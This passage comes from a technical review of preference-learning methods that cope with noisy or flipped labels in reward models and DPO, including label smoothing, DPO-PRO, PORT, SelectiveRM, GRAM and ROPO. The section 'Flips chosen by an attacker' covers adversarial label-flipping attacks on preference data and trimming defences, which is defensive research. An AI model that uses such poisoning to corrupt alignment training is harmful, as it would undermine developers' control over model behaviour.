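The radius ρ controls how much label error the trainer allows for. The least favourable target t always lies on the side of s that contradicts the model's preference. If the model favours the first response, t is s − √(ρs(1 − s)). If it favours the second, t is s + √(ρs(1 − s)). A value below 0 is set to 0, and a value above 1 is set to 1. The method assumes that the prompts and responses are reliable and only the preference is in doubt.

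With a soft score of s = 0.75 and ρ = 0.1, the target is 0.61 when the model ranks the first response higher and 0.89 when it ranks the second higher, so training settles at 0.61. At the same ρ, soft scores between about 0.35 and 0.65 give targets on opposite sides of 0.5, and training settles at exactly 0.5 (own calculation). DPO-PRO therefore discards weak preferences, whereas CALS only shrinks them.

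If a pair has only a hard label, s is 0 or 1, so the allowed range has no width and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. To get some protection in this case, Kim and colleagues suggest first smoothing the labels with a small fixed level. All pairs then have the same uncertainty, but the target still depends on whether the model agrees with the label.

The team tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with a Microsoft Phi-3 language model. They took the "true" preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed them with their opposites to simulate flipped labels. They also tested DPO-PRO on designing reward functions for a public health programme. They report that it was consistently more robust to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants. The simulated noise was a simple transformation of the reward model's output, so real soft scores may contain different errors.

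### Dropping examples and reweighting tokens

A method can leave out a doubtful label instead of softening it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models that learn a rating for each response instead of a choice between two. Its method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled responses with model predictions. The mismatch is small if the two responses have similar meanings and the label is close to the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share κ of the data, making the total mismatch as small as possible, and the rest has no influence on that training step.

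SelectiveRM relies on the assumption that correct labels agree with the labels and predictions of similar responses more often than wrong labels do. The best κ was roughly one minus the flip rate, so the trainer also needs to know roughly how many labels are wrong. After the team flipped training labels, SelectiveRM had a mean squared error of 0.063 on HelpSteer, 0.107 on UltraFeedback and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 0.083, 0.120 and 0.089 for standard training and 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062 for the best competing method. Other methods for noisy labels therefore achieved most of the improvement over standard training.

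The reward models in the main test were small networks on top of fixed representations from an existing reward model. That model had already learned about preferences, which probably made it easier to recognise labels that didn't fit. In another test, reinforcement learning with SelectiveRM raised the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.727 to 0.745.

The token weights in *PORT* work at a finer level, since a rejected response can contain correct passages and a preferred one can contain errors. The exact gradient bias from flips is too hard to minimise, so the authors minimise an upper bound plus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The solution is proportional to

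exp(−λ × flip probability × gradient length),

where λ sets the strength of the reweighting and the gradient length refers to the token's contribution to the margin. Tokens get less weight if their label is likely to be wrong and if they would move the model a long way.

The trainer doesn't know the flip probability, and calculating a gradient for every token takes a lot of compute, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all token probabilities in the batch and compares the rank of the rejected token with that of the chosen token at the same position. The weight is lower when the rejected token ranks higher. Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it explains only about a fifth of the variation. The formula for the weight is correct in the paper's main text, but the overview diagram prints it with the opposite sign, which would give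 suspicious tokens more weight.

With 30% of labels flipped on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following comparisons, the win rates were as follows:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| cDPO | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| rDPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| SamS, which filters comparisons | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

The spread over three runs was between 0.3 and 1.8 points, so PORT's lead over DPO is clear, but PORT and SamS are level on the Qwen model. The reason for the lead is less clear, because some of it could come from a change of scale. With the published settings, every token weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0 (own calculation), so PORT never reduces a token below its normal weight. It enlarges all contributions to the margin by roughly half, much as a higher penalty strength β would.

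### When the label is right and the model is wrong

All these methods except DPO-PRO discount labels partly because they conflict with a model's predictions or with similar examples. Such a conflict can mean that the annotator made a mistake or that the model has not yet learned something annotators know. Networks tend to learn easy and correctly labelled examples first, so early predictions help find mistakes, but they also learn difficult examples late even when the labels are correct.

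The table shows how strongly one correct label raises the recorded winner's margin for different values of p, the probability the model currently gives that winner (own calculation). CALS here uses contradiction rates that match the model's confidence, and forward correction uses ε = 0.1. DPO-PRO starts from labels smoothed to 0.9 and uses ρ = 0.1.

| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
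|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CALS | close to 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Forward correction, as in RE-PO | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| DPO-PRO | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

CALS discounts labels most when the model is undecided. This is a problem at the start of DPO, when every prediction is near one half and labels contradict the model about half the time. If the first 1,000 comparisons fall into the lowest bin and 480 of them contradict the model, then with α₀ = 0.1 and a prior equivalent to 100 comparisons, α rises to 0.45 and the gradient on an undecided pair shrinks to about a ninth of its hard-label size. With a prior equivalent to 10,000 comparisons, α is only 0.13 (own calculation). Huang and colleagues found it helpful to give the prior more weight in the bins near one half. They also warn that CALS needs accurate confidence estimates, which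 are hard to get from sparse or poor data.

RE-PO has the opposite problem. Like any forward correction, it gives labels almost no weight once the model is confidently wrong, so a few correct labels will hardly change an early error. FA-DPO and the ensemble can even train on the reverse of a correct label. Using ten models doesn't remove this risk, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

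The main safeguard in FA-DPO is a warm-up, in which the flip model learns from the language model's early predictions before training starts to alternate between the two models. On HH Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was between 96.8% and 98.6% with the warm-up and between 77.0% and 85.0% without it, depending on how often training switched between the models. FA-DPO also assigned clearly higher flip probabilities to flipped pairs than to unflipped ones. But length largely determined which pairs were flipped, so the test did not show whether the method can distinguish a mistake from a correct label on a difficult pair.

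When flips are equally likely on every pair, PORT's proof that reweighting reduces bias requires the flip rate to exceed the average probability that the model gives to the wrong response. That probability is one half at the start of training, so the condition fails for any flip rate below one half. The authors note that reweighting at this stage removes more correct signal than noise. The condition can hold later, once the model separates most clean pairs, but the authors apply the weights without describing a delay.

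One of their experiments also shows which pairs lose influence. They split 128 comparisons in half by how clearly the initial model already ranked the preferred response above the other. Ordinary DPO learned both halves at nearly the same speed, whereas PORT learned the clear half faster and the unclear half more slowly. The authors regard the unclear pairs as noisy or ambiguous, and a separate reward model matched only 59.4% of the reference labels for those pairs, compared with 82.8% for the clear pairs. But the split depends on the initial model's ranking, so the unclear half also contains pairs that are merely hard for that model.

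SelectiveRM keeps its similarity measure fixed during training, so the reward model's errors cannot change which responses count as similar. The model's predictions still affect how each match is scored, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the label errors form a consistent pattern.

Their survey of existing datasets shows that labels a model fails to predict can easily be mistaken for noise. They used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that disagree with a model's predictions, and it flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit. If nearly half of the SHP labels had been flipped at random, the data would contain almost no information about preferences. More likely, many choices in SHP depend on comparing the two responses, which separate ratings cannot capture.

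## What happens when a fixed smoothing level is used in practice?

Tests of a single smoothing level give mixed results. Smoothing raised accuracy by one or two percentage points in a reward model that outputs a label token, and it changed little in simulated robot control. In DPO, it lowered win rates more often than it raised them. Much of this fits the theory, but some of the gains appear where smoothing should help least according to the theory.

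### Robot control with mistaken labels

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tried smoothing on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. For each pair of short movement clips, a program always chose the one with the higher true reward. It then reversed 10% of its choices, so the labels had flip noise but no disagreement noise. Three small neural networks learned a reward function from 500 comparisons, and a reinforcement learning method called PEBBLE trained the robot on that reward.

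Lee and colleagues used smoothed targets of 0.95 and 0.05, so α was 0.05. Over five runs, they found only "marginal" gains and concluded that smoothing did not handle corrupted labels effectively.

The average gradient predicts a small effect. If the networks average over similar clips, flipping 10% of the labels gives the better clip a target of 0.9, and smoothing lowers this to 0.86. The learned margin then falls from 2.20 to 1.82, but the order of the clips stays the same (own calculation).

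Lee and colleagues took their soft labels from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, but that paper adjusts the model's prediction instead of the label. Their test therefore provides little evidence about forward correction.

On a harder task with a four-legged robot, a simulated teacher that softened only near-ties, giving them a target of 0.5, produced better results than one that always named the better clip. A fixed α softens the targets for obvious choices as much as for close ones.

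### Which labels benefit from smoothing?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tested smoothing on human preference data of varying strength. They sorted Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues by preference strength, the average margin by which ten reward models scored the recorded winner above the other response. They then trained new Llama 2 7B reward models on one tenth of the sorted data at a time.

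Smoothing helped most on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences. With hard labels, the training loss on these pairs quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was learning superficial patterns. With smoothed labels, the loss cannot approach zero (at α = 0.1 its minimum is 0.33, by my calculation), and accuracy on held-out pairs improved considerably.

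One would not expect this from the gradient formulas, because smoothing can remove little variance on such pairs and adds its largest bias there. The benefit must come from limiting overfitting.

Soft labels had almost no effect on pairs with a preference strength near zero. If annotators are evenly split, smoothing makes the updates smaller, but the labels still contain no preference for the model to learn.

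The weakest tenth had negative preference strengths, and Wang and colleagues considered most of its labels wrong. Both flipping and softening these labels reduced the harm. But when most labels in a group are wrong, a fixed smoothing level below one half still leaves the average target favoring the worse response, only less strongly. If 80% of the labels are wrong, the average target for the better response is 0.2 with hard labels, 0.26 with α = 0.1 and 0.8 after flipping every label (own calculation).

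The team also tried an adaptive margin, which trains the model to separate two responses by more when the ensemble's preference is stronger. Margins helped slightly on both close and strong pairs, and combining them with soft labels worked especially well on the strong pairs. The published formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect the gradient. This is presumably a misprint, since the margin did have an effect in the experiments.

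For the full dataset, the team smoothed only the pairs with negative preference strength and added margins to all pairs. This approach smooths selectively, as does CALS, which also beat a fixed smoothing level in its developers' own tests.

Each method's performance depended on which validation labels were used. Training on hard labels, with or without margins, gave the highest accuracy on the original validation labels. But its accuracy fluctuated strongly during training when measured against GPT-4's labels, or on the pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original annotators. The methods that flipped or softened suspicious labels were more stable on all three sets and better overall.

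Random flips in the validation labels pull every model's measured accuracy towards 50% but leave the expected ranking of the models unchanged (own reasoning), so they could not explain this reversal. Either the annotators' errors follow patterns that a reward model can learn, or GPT-4 has systematic preferences of its own. In both cases, a trainer who chooses α by accuracy on held-out labels from the same annotators may select a model because it copies their errors.

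### A reward model that predicts a label token

*GRAM* makes the strongest case for fixed smoothing, calling it "critical" for training its reward model. Most reward models read one response and return a number, but the GRAM model reads a prompt and both responses together and outputs the token A or B to indicate the better one.

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible token. Call the logits of the two labels Z_A and Z_B. If only these two tokens are allowed, the probability of A is

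e^(Z_A) / (e^(Z_A) + e^(Z_B)) = σ(Z_A − Z_B).

The difference between the logits serves as the reward margin h, and the smoothed loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model.

The model first learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without any preference labels. It then learns to pick the better response by training on up to 400,000 labelled comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons and on RewardBench, which tests unfamiliar data. The smoothing level was 0.1.

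| Training and test | No smoothing | Standard smoothing | Smoothing between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, Unified-Feedback | 68.4% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Both stages, RewardBench | 82.1% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| Second stage only, Unified-Feedback | 65.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Second stage only, RewardBench | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.2% |

Smoothing between the two labels raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 points. This is useful, but "critical" is too strong, since the first stage of training added more than 3 points on both tests. The gains are also not far above chance variation. The standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.4 points for the 1,000 test comparisons from Unified-Feedback and about 0.7 points for the roughly 3,000 from RewardBench (own calculation).

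The paper does not define standard smoothing. This method probably spreads the moved weight over the whole vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 models. At a setting of 0.1, the losing label would then get a target below one in a million, and the margin between A and B would stop growing at about 14, compared with 2.20 when all the moved weight goes to the other label (own calculation). This would explain why the standard version had less effect.

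In a test that varied the smoothing level for an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on unfamiliar data (RewardBench) peaked at 85.1% with α = 0.1 and fell at higher levels. The results on familiar data (Unified-Feedback) are less clear, because the text first describes accuracy as rising up to α = 0.1 and then places the best result, 71.9%, at about α = 0.01. The second statement fits the main results better, since the same model scored 70.4% on Unified-Feedback with α = 0.1. If it is right, the best smoothing level was about ten times higher for unfamiliar data than for familiar data.

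### Would a model with a scalar output benefit as much?

*GRAM* does not answer this question, because none of its ordinary reward models used smoothing. The two losses are equal, which suggests that the results should carry over to ordinary reward models, but the models differ in what they can represent and in how reinforcement learning uses their output.

An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, so it can only approximate smoothed target margins that don't add up across pairs. A model that takes both responses as input together can fit a separate margin for each pair.

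GRAM also uses a different form of reward for reinforcement learning. The model compares each new response with a reference response in both orders, because language models are often biased towards one position. The reward is the average of the two probabilities that the new response is better, so it lies between 0 and 1.

If the model fits its targets freely, smoothing at α = 0.1 shrinks every difference between two predicted preference probabilities by 20%. The GRAM team also standardised rewards by their recent mean and variance, which removes a constant factor like this. An ordinary reward model uses margins as rewards, and smoothing compresses those unevenly, which standardising cannot undo (own reasoning).

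### Effects on later reinforcement learning

GRAM used its 8-billion-parameter reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B with PPO, and GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval. These are the win rates and RewardBench accuracies for the reward models that learned only from labelled comparisons.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Win rate after PPO | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 80.0% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
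| Standard smoothing, 0.1 | 80.7% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Hard labels, some parameters frozen | 82.6% | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The full GRAM model, with both training stages and smoothing between the two labels, reached 12.6% before the adjustment for length.

Smoothing raised ranking accuracy by 0.7 points and win rate by 2.1 points. Freezing part of the model improved accuracy more but the final policy slightly less. Ranking accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a smoothed reward model will work in reinforcement learning. The win-rate gain equals about 17 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts (own calculation), so it could be partly due to chance.

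Wang and colleagues studied the stability of PPO. They removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes faults in the reward easier to see. With a reward model trained on hard labels, the policy's distance from its starting point grew rapidly late in training and fluctuated strongly. The distance grew steadily when the team had flipped or softened the reward model's suspicious labels. Adding margins without correcting any labels did not make the growth steady, which suggests that the labels caused the instability.

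### DPO with injected flips

Liang and colleagues compared DPO, cDPO and rDPO after reversing 0, 20 or 40% of the labels in the datasets UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, or, for TL;DR, against the summaries annotators chose. Each cell gives the win rates of DPO, cDPO and rDPO in that order.

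| Model and dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 76.3 / 87.0 | 86.2 / 63.6 / 84.5 | 82.7 / 58.9 / 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.8 / 65.1 / 68.5 | 68.3 / 61.6 / 67.8 | 65.8 / 62.1 / 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 / 59.4 / 62.4 | 56.8 / 56.6 / 54.4 | 49.6 / 49.4 / 52.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 54.0 / 57.8 | 56.2 / 55.4 / 57.0 | 54.0 / 54.2 / 55.9 |
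| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.1 / 52.2 / 49.8 | 46.1 / 50.8 / 50.2 | 44.7 / 48.2 / 49.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 / 52.2 / 54.8 | 42.4 / 47.4 / 49.0 | 35.2 / 43.0 / 46.0 |

cDPO beat DPO in only 6 of the 18 comparisons, all of them with Llama. It also trailed DPO in both of Chowdhury and colleagues' DPO experiments. Its worst results were on UltraFeedback with Mistral, where it lost more than 20 points to DPO at both flip rates. The gap without added flips is harder to interpret, because the DPO score of 90.6 is a published result for another team's model.

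rDPO, which uses negative smoothing, follows the pattern that theory predicts. It lost to DPO in all six comparisons without added flips, won three of six at 20%, and won all six at 40%. Some of these differences are small. On AlpacaEval, which supplied the prompts for the first two datasets, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points (own calculation). But the steady shift across models and datasets is hard to attribute to chance.

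The difference between Mistral and Llama may depend on how much the flips damaged ordinary DPO. On TL;DR with Llama, DPO lost 21.6 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. Positive smoothing limits such damage by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, DPO still improved the policy a great deal despite the flipped labels, and a policy that stayed close to its starting point would have missed most of that improvement. Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

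They do say that cDPO tolerates noise only at α = 0.5, but at that level training leaves the model unchanged.

Their own method, ROPO, instead adds the term σ(−h) to the DPO loss, where h is the recorded winner's margin, and gives it 14 times the weight of the ordinary loss. Since σ(−h) and σ(h) add up to 1, random flips at rate ε change the term's average to (1 − 2ε)σ(−h) + ε. The flips rescale the term and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum. That minimum is at an extreme prediction of 0 or 1, so the term favours correct rankings over accurate probabilities.

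ROPO also discards the 20% of comparisons with the highest losses and adds new ones built from the model's own responses. For Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering raised it to 88.1%. Adding the new comparisons lowered it to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in this test the new loss contributed about twice as much as filtering.

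### Flips chosen by an attacker

The flips in these DPO tests were random, whereas an attacker would choose the labels whose reversal does the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study such attacks in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from normalisation.

For such a policy, reversing a label shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the model currently predicts. A defender can therefore calculate before training how much reversing each label would shift the gradient. The proposed defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest shifts, where K is the maximum number of labels the attacker could have reversed. A softer version gives these pairs less weight.

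Yang and colleagues divide the resulting gradient error into the bias that the defence causes on clean data and the part of the attack that the defence doesn't remove. The error under label smoothing can be divided the same way. Smoothing reduces the gradient shift from each flip to 1 − 2α of its original size, but it also shifts the gradient of every unflipped label.

If all the shifts have the same size and direction, 5% flips move the hard-label gradient by 5% of that size. Smoothing with α = 0.1 raises this to 14%, the same as the effective flip rate for random flips. In this case, positive smoothing increases the gradient error whenever the attacker controls less than half the labels. Smoothing can reduce the error only if the shifts from honest labels largely cancel while those from the attacker's labels do not (own calculation).

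The guarantee for trimming has a similar weakness. Its closed-form bound on the gradient error is always larger than the bound for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the K largest shifts divided by the number of comparisons (own calculation). The true error may be much smaller than either bound, and Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not rank defences. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the high-impact pairs that trimming removes.

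### Why do the results differ?

The type and rate of noise explain part of the pattern. Positive smoothing cannot correct for flipped labels on average, so the weak results in robot control and for cDPO are unsurprising. The gains in reward models came from datasets without added flips, where overconfidence may have been a bigger problem than mistaken labels.

Batch size explains less of smoothing's effect than the theory suggests. *GRAM* trained its single-stage models on batches of 256 comparisons. At that size, the best α should be close to zero if the gradients share a direction, but smoothing at 0.1 still improved accuracy. Either gradients from different comparisons are nearly unrelated, or the gain has little to do with gradient noise. Wang and colleagues' results on strong preferences favour the second explanation.

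Longer training gives a model more chances to memorise wrong labels. With 20% flips on TL;DR, Mistral's win rate under ordinary DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. Smoothing might be more useful in long runs. But the GRAM models saw each labelled comparison only once during fine-tuning, so reduced memorisation of individual labels can't explain their improvement. The robot's reward model used its 500 labels repeatedly and gained almost nothing from smoothing.

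The measured effect of smoothing also depends on the score used. With enough data and a fully flexible model, a fixed α does not change which of two responses ranks higher, so any change in ranking accuracy comes from limited data, a limited model or the course of training. DPO win rates depend on how far the policy moves, which smoothing directly restricts.

### Missing measurements

Smoothing should have its clearest effect on calibration, but neither *GRAM* nor Wang and colleagues report a calibration error for their smoothed models. Wang and colleagues show that hard-label training eventually pushes most predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1, on both training and validation data. They also cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. Near-certain predictions are hard to justify on such data, so some smoothing would probably improve calibration.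 Flipping suspicious labels, by contrast, made the predictions extreme in about half as many training steps.

The tests of fixed smoothing also measure the trained models rather than the bias and variance of their gradients. Yang and colleagues come closest by splitting the gradient error into parts. But they compare the gradient with the one from unattacked hard labels, which still contains disagreement noise. Their analysis also treats the dataset as fixed, so it has no variance term.

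Measuring the bias and variance directly would require preference data with many votes per pair. The share of votes for each response would estimate q, and a saved copy of the model would supply p and ∇h. A researcher could then calculate the bias and variance for any α and batch size without training a new model for each setting.
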